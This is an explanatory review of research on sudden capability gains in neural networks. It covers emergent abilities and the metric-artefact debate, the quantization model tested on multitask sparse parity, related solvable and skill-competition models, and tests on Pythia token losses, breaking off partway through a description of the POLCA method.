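# Toy models of sudden capability gain in neural networks: learning hidden structure, and whether language models behave the same way

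## What a sudden gain in capability is, and how toy models study it

A sudden gain in capability occurs when a neural network's performance on a task stays nearly flat, often at the level of guessing, while some quantity grows, and then rises over a short stretch of that growth. The quantity may be training steps, training data or parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). Researchers have reported sudden gains in arithmetic, exam questions, word puzzles and grammar. One family of explanations is that the network has just learned a piece of structure hidden in its data. Structure means a regularity in the process that generates the data, such as a grammar rule, which makes several tasks easier once the network has learned it. Real text contains too many regularities for anyone to list, so researchers test the idea on toy models, which are small tasks or sets of equations whose structure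 they know because they built it.

### Next-token prediction and loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Each adjustment is one training step.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and certainty costs nothing. The average loss over a large body of text falls in a very regular way as models grow, usually along a power law:

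L(N) = E + A·N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters, E is the part of the loss that remains however large the model gets, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. Under a power law, every doubling of N cuts the rest of the loss by the same fraction, about 7 per cent if α is 0.1. In *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026), this formula fits eight models of the public Pythia suite, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with an R² of 0.9994, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The loss shows no large step across these models, and one would have been visible even though three adjustable constants can fit eight points fairly easily.

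A smooth average loss can hide abrupt changes in single abilities, because most abilities affect only a small share of tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, gives an example involving attention heads. These are components of a transformer, the standard design for language models, and each computes how much information to carry over from every other token in the text. Some become induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, so that after A B C A B the model predicts C. In the models the review describes, induction heads form between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the models' ability to use a long context improves sharply, while the overall loss shows only a small bump.

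Researchers can see such events because they save checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights from partway through training. They also repeat runs with different seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its data. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes the Pythia checkpoints, which were saved at the start, at every power of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. When checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a rise that takes 300 steps looks the same as one that takes 900. The study uses ten runs with different starting weights for each of five model sizes. Repeating runs shows whether the timing of a gain depends on the task or on one run's random choices.

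### Emergent abilities and the axes of scale

Much of the debate goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' performance curve. One example is adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on these problems over several orders of magnitude of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training), and then the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion parameters. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 emergent abilities in the 2022 paper's appendix.

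The definition refers only to model scale, which covers several quantities that tend to grow together. Larger models usually receive more compute, but many model families use the same number of training examples at every size, so Wei and colleagues did not plot abilities against data. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 operations did much better. The successful models ranged from 70 billion to 280 billion parameters, so the point at which the gain appears is much more consistent when measured in compute than in parameters.

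A jump along one axis of scale is therefore not evidence of a jump along another. The three axes ask different things:

- **Training steps:** when does this network, on this data, acquire the ability?
- **Data:** how many examples must a dataset contain before a network can acquire the ability from it?
- **Parameters:** how large must a network be?

Grokking separates the first axis from the other two. In the standard experiment, a small network learns modular addition (addition on a clock face) from a fixed set of sums. It soon fits those sums, but its accuracy on unseen sums stays near chance for many more steps before rising sharply. The dataset and network stay the same size throughout, so the rise happens over the course of training. A separate experiment is needed to test whether networks given slightly more data, each trained to the end, would also differ sharply.

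Language models usually see each passage only once, so steps and data increase together and a single training curve cannot separate their effects. To separate them, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained copies of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words, on fixed datasets of different sizes and evaluated each copy at its best checkpoint. Attention heads that follow grammatical relations appeared over a narrow range of dataset sizes, so in this case the change is sudden as the amount of data increases. In a simplified mathematical model, under certain limiting conditions, they also derived a formula relating the amount of data at which heads specialise to when they do so in training. They add that other abrupt changes may come purely from the dynamics of training, with no corresponding change as dataset size increases.

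### The objection that the metric creates the jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p of getting one token right equals e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too. If the test requires an exact match, the model gets a point only when all L tokens of the answer are right. The chance of this is p^L if errors on different tokens are independent. When L is large, a gradual rise in p produces a steep rise in p^L.

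For sums whose answers have ten digits, with one token per digit, exact match rises from about 0.11 to 0.60 when accuracy on each digit rises from 0.80 to 0.95.

| Accuracy on one digit | Exact match on ten digits | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The second and third columns describe the same models, but the second looks like a sudden gain and the third like steady progress. Small tests make the gain look even more sudden. A model with 0.50 accuracy per digit gets about one sum in a thousand right, so it will most likely score zero on a test of a hundred sums and appear to have no ability.

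Schaeffer and colleagues checked this account on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They rescored the same answers using token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to reach the right answer, instead of exact match. Performance then improved smoothly rather than jumping. With a larger test set, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. These were exact match and a multiple-choice metric that gives full marks if the right option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise.

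A year earlier, Wei and colleagues had warned that exact match could hide gradual gains. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved in small models while the headline scores stayed near chance. But they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to produce an exact string of tokens. Multiple-choice scores still have a threshold, however. On a question with four options, the score stays at zero as the probability of the right option rises from 0.10 to 0.24, but the answer gets full marks at 0.26 if the other three options are about equally likely. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, the jumps disappeared there too.

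Their claim covers only some previously reported cases, and they could not query several of the models in which others had reported jumps. They did not conclude that language models never gain abilities suddenly.

### Jumps that a continuous metric does not remove

A smooth curve under a continuous metric is evidence against a sudden gain only if the metric tracks the ability. A poorly chosen continuous metric can hide a jump, much as a threshold can make gradual improvement look like one. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi et al., 2024), which argues that emergence should mean more than a steep curve on one task, gives a simple example. If the right answer is 21, then 22 and 11 have the same edit distance from it because each has one wrong digit, but 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. A model could therefore get much better at predicting single digits without getting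 much closer to knowing how to add.

Some jumps also persist under metrics without thresholds. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve once the model's overall loss had fallen below a certain value. This is the most direct reply to the objection, but the plots have loss on the horizontal axis, so they do not show how abrupt the change would look against steps, data or parameters. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained with different seeds. For models that learn addition, it replaces exact match with the largest loss on any one token of the answer, a continuous measure that is just as strict. The scores of different seeds still fall into separate clusters,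 which thresholds alone cannot explain. BERT's training loss, which is also continuous, drops sharply too.

If the metric creates the jump on ten-digit sums, accuracy on single digits might rise steadily over four successive checkpoints, from 0.80 to 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. A jump that the metric did not create would also appear in single-digit accuracy, which might stay near the chance level for ten digits at 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11, then reach 0.93. The checkpoints must be close enough together to show that the rise is short. Other continuous measures should change at the same point, as they do in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), where several statistics of the models' output and vocabulary shift together. The mix of questions also needs checking, according to Zhao (2026) in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning.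 Scores on a benchmark with both easy and hard items can stay flat while performance falls on the easy items and improves on the hard ones, then rise suddenly when the two changes no longer cancel.

In late 2026, Barez and colleagues judge that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, and that nobody has yet settled which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model. Even a real jump in performance can have a gradual cause. In grokking, the part of the network that performs the general calculation grows gradually during the long period when accuracy is flat, and accuracy jumps only when that part takes over from memorised answers.

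### Grammars and the method of toy models

To say that a network has just learned a piece of structure, researchers need to know what structure the data contain. Formal grammars are one way to arrange that. A context-free grammar has two sorts of symbols: terminals, which appear in the finished string, and non-terminals, which stand for something still to be filled in. A production rule replaces one non-terminal with a string of other symbols. The grammar is context-free because a rule applies whatever stands to the left or right of the symbol. Two rules are enough for an example:

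S → a S b

S → a b

Starting from S, the first rule gives a S b. Applying it again gives a a S b b, and the second rule then finishes the string as a a a b b b. Every string of this grammar is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. If a coin flip picks the rule each time, the next letter after each a is equally likely to be a or b, so no model can average a loss below 0.69 at those positions. After the first b, the rest of the string is certain, so the loss there shows whether a network has learned the structure. It will be near zero if the network has learned to match the two counts, but not if it has learned only which letters are common. Knowing the structure would also help the network finish half-written strings or pick out faulty ones.

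Researchers generate data with a known structure, train networks on it, and measure the point along an axis of scale where the networks learn that structure. They then derive a prediction from the structure, ideally an equation for where the rise occurs, and look for the same pattern in real language models. According to Zhao, a useful toy model must contain a real bottleneck and predict a curve, because an analogy alone is not enough.

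In the toy task studied by Catteau and colleagues, a network with two attention heads must find the one informative item in a sequence of random ones. The signal in that item has a constant part and a part that flips its sign from one sequence to the next. With little data, both heads learn the same pattern and pick up only the constant part. Above a threshold amount of data, which the equations predict, the heads specialise, each learning one sign of the flipping part, and the error falls faster. Simulated networks follow the predicted curves closely. In BERT, specialised heads also appear over a narrow range of dataset sizes, but the equations do not predict which range. Many mechanisms could produce a curve that is flat and then steep, so a similar shape is weak evidence for any one of them. Correctly predicting where the rise will come, or how far it will move when the data change, would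 be much stronger evidence.

Toy models of sudden gains differ mainly in the structure built into their data. In the simplest, the data require many separate skills, and a network learns each skill completely or not at all. In others, success depends on combining skills, or on a chain of reasoning steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Percolation models link concepts in a graph whose parts join up only when there are enough connections. Layered grammars arrange production rules in levels, so that learning the lower levels makes the higher ones learnable. Researchers look for counterparts of these structures in real language models by examining the losses on single tokens, the order in which abilities appear, and attention heads that come to follow the grammar of a sentence.

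## Independent skills learned one by one: the multitask sparse parity task

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that much of what a language model learns is a long list of separate skills. On their account, the average loss curve is smooth because it is the sum of a very large number of small drops, each at a different point.

### The three quantization hypotheses

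Michaud and colleagues use the word quantum for an indivisible skill or piece of knowledge, such as a single fact or the routine for continuing a numbered list. The name comes from Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. They make three conjectures:

1. Many prediction problems break down into separate quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and its performance depends only on which ones it has learned.
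2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first. Greater scale simply takes a network further down the same list.
3. The share of examples that need a given quantum falls as a power law down the list.

The third conjecture resembles Zipf's law for words, under which a few words are very common and most are rare.

### From skill frequencies to scaling exponents

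Let p_k be the share of examples that need the k-th quantum. The third hypothesis gives

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1. The derivation also assumes that each example depends on only one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such examples monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene. On these examples the loss is b before the network learns the quantum and a afterwards, with the same a and b for every quantum.

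A network that has learned the first n quanta has a loss of a everywhere, plus an extra b − a on the examples that need a quantum further down the list:

L_n = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

When n is large, an integral approximates this sum. The integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α, so

L_n ≈ a + (b − a)/(α·ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α)

The removable part of the loss therefore falls as n^(−α). Turning this into a scaling law requires writing n as a function of parameters, data or training steps.

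If every quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for N/C quanta, and the removable loss falls as N^(−α). For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A dataset of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of quantum k, so the last quantum the network can learn, n, satisfies D·p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^(−(α+1)), n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the removable loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

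The exponent for training steps is also α/(α+1) if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. The reasoning is that a quantum half as common contributes half as much to the gradient, which determines how far each training step moves each parameter, so the network should need twice as many steps to learn it.

With α = 0.4, the exponents are 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data and steps. Halving the removable loss takes 5.7 times as many parameters, or 11 times as much data.

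Assuming that every quantum requires the same resources is a convenience. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lets the required number of parameters and relevant tokens vary by task, and uses that version to argue that network designs able to express more kinds of computation should scale better.

However, a matching power law is weak evidence for the hypotheses. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) finds that deep-learning theorists rediscovered a mechanism already known from studies of debugging, assembly and repair work, with the same exponent α/(α+1). It also identifies three distinct mechanisms that produce learning curves of indistinguishable shape. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine skills one at a time, using a task where they know what the skills are.

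### The multitask sparse parity task

In sparse parity, the input is a string of n random bits. The answer is 0 if a fixed set of k of those bits contains an even number of 1s, and 1 if it contains an odd number. The network has to learn from examples which k bits matter.

The multitask version contains many such problems, each with its own set of relevant bits. Extra control bits at the front of the string, exactly one of which is 1, show which problem to solve. Here is an input with three subtasks and eight task bits:

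control bits 0 1 0, task bits 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0

The second control bit is on, so the second subtask applies. Suppose its relevant positions are 2, 4 and 7. The bits there are 0, 1 and 1, which include an even number of 1s, so the answer is 0. If the control bits were instead 1 0 0 and the first subtask used positions 1, 5 and 6, the same eight task bits would give the answer 1.

Parity fits the first hypothesis well because knowing only some of the positions doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found two of the three positions is still right only half the time, since the third bit reverses the answer in half of all cases. The skills are also independent, so knowing the positions for one subtask doesn't help the network find those for another.

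Michaud and colleagues used 500 subtasks, 100 task bits and three relevant bits per subtask, with α = 0.4. Each training step used a batch of 20,000 examples, which contained the most common subtask about 6,900 times, the 100th about 11 times and the rarest about once. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and trained for 200,000 steps. In separate runs, they trained networks repeatedly on fixed datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

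The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. These drops came at different points for different subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, and the mean loss fell smoothly along an approximate power law. This happened along all three axes of scale, though the results for parameters were noisier, possibly because the starting weights affect which subtasks a network learns. The choice of metric can't explain the drops, because the loss is continuous.

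The timing fitted the model less well. The 100th subtask is 100^1.4, or about 630, times rarer than the first, so the model implies that a network takes about 630 times as long to learn it. In the experiment, learning time scaled with a subtask's frequency p as p^(−0.81) rather than p^(−1), which makes the 100th subtask only about 185 times slower to learn than the first.

Because the network learned rare subtasks earlier than predicted, the mean loss also fell faster than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 in training steps instead of 0.29. The earlier learning alone would raise the exponent only to 0.35. Some of the remaining difference probably arises because there are only 500 subtasks, so the loss approaches zero as the network learns the last of them.

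The loss also fell faster with data than predicted when α was small. Michaud and colleagues suspect that their stopping rule caused this. They recorded each network at its lowest average test loss, before it had learned some of the rarer subtasks. The number of subtasks that networks eventually learned did grow roughly as D^(1/(α+1)).

### Why a network learns one parity abruptly

The quantization model assumes that each skill arrives in a jump but does not explain why. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) partly explain the jumps in an earlier study of single parity problems, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. They trained 15 network configurations on strings of 10 to 30 bits, of which two to four were relevant. All 15 could solve the problems, and almost all made no visible progress for a long time before their error fell rapidly.

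Two results suggest that training does not find the right bits by random search. If it did, some runs would succeed very early by luck, but none did in a million runs. The time to success also depended mostly on the network's starting weights, and runs with the same starting weights but different random examples finished at similar times.

Barak and colleagues show that the network makes steady progress during the plateau. In the case they analyse, the average gradient is slightly larger for the weights attached to relevant bits than for the others, from the start of training. This difference is smaller for longer strings, but it keeps pushing the same weights in the same direction. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grows throughout the plateau, while the loss and accuracy barely change.

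A simplified network shows why the end of the process is so fast. It splits the input into k blocks with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the k sums together. The gradient on each relevant weight is then the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks, and the average gradient on every irrelevant weight is zero. With three blocks and all weights starting at 1, the relevant weights share the same value w, which follows

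dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t)

in suitable units of time. Halfway to t = 1, the relevant weights have only doubled. They reach 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. In a long string, the contributions of the many irrelevant bits drown out a weight that has merely doubled, so accuracy stays close to chance for most of that time. Barak and colleagues prove that, for three or more relevant bits, the share of training that this network spends with an error of at least 49 per cent approaches 100 per cent as the string gets longer.

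### An S-shaped curve from a product of two weights

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, built a model of the multitask problem that can be solved by hand. They gave it the correct parity function for every subtask in advance. The model only has to learn how strongly to use each function. That strength is the product of two trainable weights, a and b, similar to how a signal in a two-layer network passes through one weight in each layer.

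Take a subtask with frequency p and let the correct strength be 1. The loss on the subtask is ½(1 − ab)², and training with learning rate η changes the weights as follows:

da/dt = η·p·b·(1 − ab)

db/dt = η·p·a·(1 − ab)

Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other. If they start equal they stay equal, and their product R = ab obeys

dR/dt = 2η·p·R·(1 − R)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a limit. Growth is slow when R is near 0, because there is little to build on, and slow again when R is near 1, because little error is left. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

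R(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/R(0) − 1)·e^(−2ηpt))

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a model with a single weight θ behaves differently. Its equation is dθ/dt = η·p·(1 − θ), so it learns fastest at the beginning and has no plateau. The table gives the time each model takes to reach three levels of strength, in units of 1/(ηp).

| Model and starting strength | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
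| Single weight, starting at 0 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Product of two, starting at 0.001 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Product of two, starting at 0.000001 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 8.4 |

The rise from 5 to 95 per cent takes 2.9 units in every row. The product delays the rise without making it faster, and the delay is longer when the weights start smaller. How sudden the gain looks therefore depends partly on the starting weights.

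A skill's wait and rise both lengthen in proportion to its rarity, so a skill that is 630 times rarer looks just as abrupt on a logarithmic time axis but much more gradual when plotted against the number of steps. The skills do not always arrive one at a time. With α = 0.4 and small starting weights, the first skill can finish before the second begins, but the eleventh begins only about 14 per cent later than the tenth, so their curves overlap unless the starting strength is extraordinarily small.

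Nam and colleagues rigorously derived the exponents of the quantization model for their own model, then compared it with an ordinary two-layer network on five subtasks with α = 0.6. Real networks have to discover the parity functions, so they adjusted the model using a network trained on only one subtask. They set one constant each for training time, data and network size: a factor of 22 in learning time, 800 examples per skill and four hidden neurons per skill. The adjusted model then predicted fairly well when the five-subtask network would learn the other skills. At 800 examples per skill, the dataset needs about 1,350 examples in total for the network to learn the most common skill and about 17,700 for the rarest.

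However, the model doesn't match the real network exactly. The real network takes longer to perfect each skill because several neurons contribute and some are slow. Its gains are also more abrupt than the model's as the dataset grows. Small networks sometimes use their neurons to learn a rare skill and fail to learn a common one.

The largest simplification is that the skills come ready-made. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) removes this simplification in a different setting, where a network with one hidden layer has to find hidden directions in its input. The paper proves that the network learns each direction at a separate time, which depends on the strength of that direction's signal, and that the total loss follows a power law.

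### Skills that compete for the same parameters

In the results so far, networks learned each skill independently of the others. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one of them ten times rarer than the other. If the two were learned independently, the rare task should have taken ten times as long, but it took only about twice as long. It began to improve rapidly just as the network finished learning the common one. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect.

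To explain it, they use a Geometry model. It treats the network's parameters as a point θ in a space with many dimensions, starting at θ₀, and gives each skill i its own direction t_i in that space. The level of a skill is the distance travelled in its direction:

s_i = (θ − θ₀)·t_i

The loss is the sum of p_i(1 − s_i)² over all skills. How fast a rare skill is learned depends on the training method. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a skill that appears a tenth as often is learned a tenth as fast. SignGD uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. Until the common skill is learned, its larger gradients determine nearly all the signs, and the rare skill makes almost no progress. The common skill's gradients then vanish, and the rare skill gets full-sized steps. In simulations with two skills, the rare skill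 finishes in about twice the time the common one takes, however rare it is. Adam, the method Michaud and colleagues used, falls between plain gradient descent and SignGD.

The Domino model is the limiting case, in which each skill is far rarer than the one before and the network learns them strictly in turn, taking the same time t₀ for each. The n-th skill is complete at time n·t₀, so the loss falls as S^(−α), where S is the number of training steps, instead of S^(−α/(α+1)). Under the Domino model, the 100th parity subtask should take 100 times as long to learn as the first. The quantization model predicts 630 times, and the measured figure is 185. When Liu and colleagues repeated the 500-subtask experiment with several settings of Adam, the best settings also tended to give exponents between the two predictions. Frequency still determines the order in which skills appear, but the training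 method has a large effect on the time between them.

Competition becomes more complicated when there are more skills than parameters. The directions t_i can't all be at right angles, so learning one skill may help or harm another. In the Geometry model, performance on some skills improves and then worsens, and on others it never gets better than guessing. The scaling exponents also change. If frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, so that α = 0, the quantization model predicts an exponent of zero for parameters, but simulations of the Geometry model with 1,000 skills give about 0.34. Liu and colleagues note that this happens to equal the exponent measured for DeepMind's Chinchilla language models.

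Work on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, raises a broader doubt about the third hypothesis. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that the loss depends on a power law in the feature frequencies only when superposition is weak. When superposition is strong, the loss is close to a power law in network width, whatever the frequencies are. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for training time. With superposition, the power-law exponent is about 1 regardless of the data, and training can be up to ten times faster than when the network learns features in sequence. If large language models rely heavily on superposition, their smooth loss curves may not come from learning separate skills one after another.

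### Skills with prerequisites

Michaud and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that quanta might depend on one another. Liu and colleagues tested a simple case with three equally common tasks: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The network began to learn the third task only after it had mastered the other two. When they replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network learned it much later. Learning the original four-bit task therefore depended on the two-bit tasks, not just on competition among tasks for the network's parameters.

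Training on simpler subtasks can determine whether a network learns a composite skill at all. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, used four subtasks, each with four relevant bits out of 64, and a composite task whose answer is the parity of all 16 relevant bits. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits from 64, but nearly 5 × 10^14 ways to choose 16. None of the 40 networks trained on only the composite task learned it within 2 billion examples. When the training data also included the four subtasks, 27 of 40 did, most of them in fewer than 200 million examples.

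Networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task much faster than networks with one, probably because the first layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them. All five tasks were equally common in the mixed data, yet the composite task was learned last, so frequency alone doesn't determine the order of learning. The researchers call the task fairly contrived and are unsure whether real tasks show equally strong effects.

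Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, replace the single list with a partial order. Some quanta must come before others, while unrelated quanta can come in either order. Of the quanta whose prerequisites are in place, the network should next learn the one with the highest value of

priority = demand / conditional complexity

Demand is the share of examples that need the quantum. Conditional complexity measures how hard the quantum is to learn given what the network already knows. For example, computing x^8 directly is hard, but it is much easier for a network that can already square a number, because it only has to square three times.

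They tested the theory on parities combined by NAND, a logical operation that gives 0 only if both inputs are 1. In a first experiment without combinations, a network learned 64 two-bit parities that appeared at different frequencies. More frequent tasks were generally learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time, where −1 would be a perfect ordering. Changing the random seed or reassigning the frequencies gave correlations from −0.63 to −0.77. Even among these equally complex skills, frequency was therefore a good but far from complete guide to the learning order.

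A task with two parts should improve in two steps, and the theory predicts the loss between them. Suppose the answer is the NAND of two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A network that can compute neither input has a loss of 0.81 bits, because the answer is 1 three times out of four. Now suppose the network has learned to compute only the first input. When that input is 0, the answer is always 1 and the loss is zero. When it is 1, the answer depends entirely on the unknown input, so the best the network can do is assign each answer a probability of one half, which gives a loss of one bit (0.69 in natural-logarithm units). The average loss is therefore half a bit.

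Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 such tasks, each combining a single bit of its own with a three-bit parity shared with seven other tasks. On the task they highlight, the network learned the private part by about step 750, and the loss then stayed near half a bit until it learned the shared part about 12,000 steps later. The shared part came second even though eight tasks needed it, presumably because a three-bit parity is much harder to find than a single bit. This two-stage pattern comes from one run, and the researchers caution that it doesn't prove that the network computes the two parts separately internally.

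Networks don't always need to learn simpler tasks first. In another experiment, every composite task built on a simpler parent task. When the composite tasks were only slightly more frequent than their parents, the network always learned the parent first. When they were five times as frequent, it learned the composite task first in 73 of 96 cases, apparently without relying on the parent. This was feasible because these composites involved only a few bits, whereas no network learned the 16-bit parity without its parts.

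### Which skills should appear suddenly

In its basic form, the model predicts a sudden gain for any skill that depends on a single mechanism, with the most frequently used skills appearing first. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast an ability if they could estimate how often it would help predict the training text.

Performance on a broader task should jump only if the quanta the task needs are close together in the learning order. If they are spread out, performance improves in many small steps and looks gradual. The later work revises the predicted learning order more than the shape of the curves. A model can learn a common skill late if that skill has a rare or difficult prerequisite, and performance on a two-part task may plateau a second time before the model learns the whole task.

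Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is that everything a network learns is discrete. Language models often improve gradually, and supporters of the theory can always attribute this to many unseen quanta. A smooth underlying process would be a simpler explanation. Parity tasks can't show which explanation is right, because their designers made each skill all-or-nothing. A test on real text has to track the loss on individual tokens.

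## Testing the independent-skills model on the token losses of language models

Researchers test the independent-skills model on real text by recording the loss on the same tokens across many model sizes or checkpoints and looking for abrupt drops. The results are harder to interpret than those of the parity task because nobody knows in advance which skills are required to predict a token, or how many.

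### Tokens that need one skill and tokens that need several

Michaud and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023, alongside their parity experiments. They measured the losses of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of held-out text. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size and changed little at the others, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes.

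"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" calls a token monogenic if its loss depends on one quantum, and polygenic if several quanta each reduce it. The last word of "The capital of Australia is Canberra" could be polygenic. A model that knows only which words are common might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.001. Learning that a place name fits here might raise this to 0.05, and learning that Canberra is the capital might raise it to 0.9. The loss would fall from 6.9 to 3.0 and then to 0.1, in two drops that could come at very different model sizes.

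The derivation of the scaling exponents assumes that every token is monogenic, so the Pythia results count against the simplest form of the independent-skills model. The distribution of losses also differs from that in the parity task, where a network's loss on a subtask is usually either high or close to zero. In the Pythia models, losses near zero are the most common, and they become more common as the models grow, but there is no second peak at a high loss. Most of the average loss comes from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, which the language model gave a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000.

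Even the single drops are uncertain evidence, because Michaud and colleagues had only one model of each size, and a chance difference between two training runs could look like a jump. They note that averaging over several seeds at each size would show whether the loss falls abruptly.

### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues also tried to identify the quanta themselves. They computed the gradient of the loss for each token. If a model uses the same internal mechanism to predict two tokens, the two gradients should point in similar directions.

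They applied this idea to the smallest Pythia model and 10,000 tokens that it already predicted well (loss below 0.1). They measured the angle between every pair of gradients and ran spectral clustering, which groups similar items together. With 400 clusters, many of the groups made sense. Most contained predictions of the same token, usually for the same reason. One cluster contained different numbers, all of which continued a numbered sequence.

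The model predicts the size distribution of these clusters. If the k-th most common quantum has a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a log-log plot of cluster size against rank should have a slope of −(α+1). The average loss of the first six Pythia models gave α = 0.083, so the expected slope was about −1.08. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the measured slope was about −1.24.

Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two values are compatible, but so are many others. A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 implies an α between 0.04 and 0.44. Halving the removable loss takes about five times as many parameters if α is 0.44, and more than 30 million times as many if α is 0.04. The method also assumes that each token depends on only one quantum, which the researchers consider unrealistic.

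The expected slope is also uncertain. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the same Pythia losses with a constant E for the irreducible loss, which the 2023 fit had left out. This nearly doubled the exponent and reduced the squared error of the fit almost tenfold. The larger exponent gives an expected slope of around −1.15, which is closer to the measured value, but the clustering is too imprecise for the improvement to mean much.

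### Splitting the loss by direction in weight space

A polygenic token needs a method that can separate the effects of several skills on one prediction. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, propose one called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). Like the Geometry model, it treats training as the movement of a point through weight space, and it estimates how much each direction of movement changes the loss on each token. It has three steps:

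1. **Choose the directions.** At regular checkpoints, find the direction in which the loss surface curves most strongly, at right angles to the directions already chosen. Drop any direction in which the movement raises the average loss over the whole of training.
2. **Divide up the loss.** Between two checkpoints, multiply the slope of a token's loss in one direction by the distance the weights moved in that direction. With a small correction for curvature, this gives the part of the token's loss change that comes from that direction.
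3. **Group the tokens.** Add up the changes to get a curve for each token in each direction, then cluster tokens with similar curves, one direction at a time.

Suppose a token's loss has a slope of −3 in one direction and +2 in another, and the weights move by 0.1 in both. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2. The ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.1.

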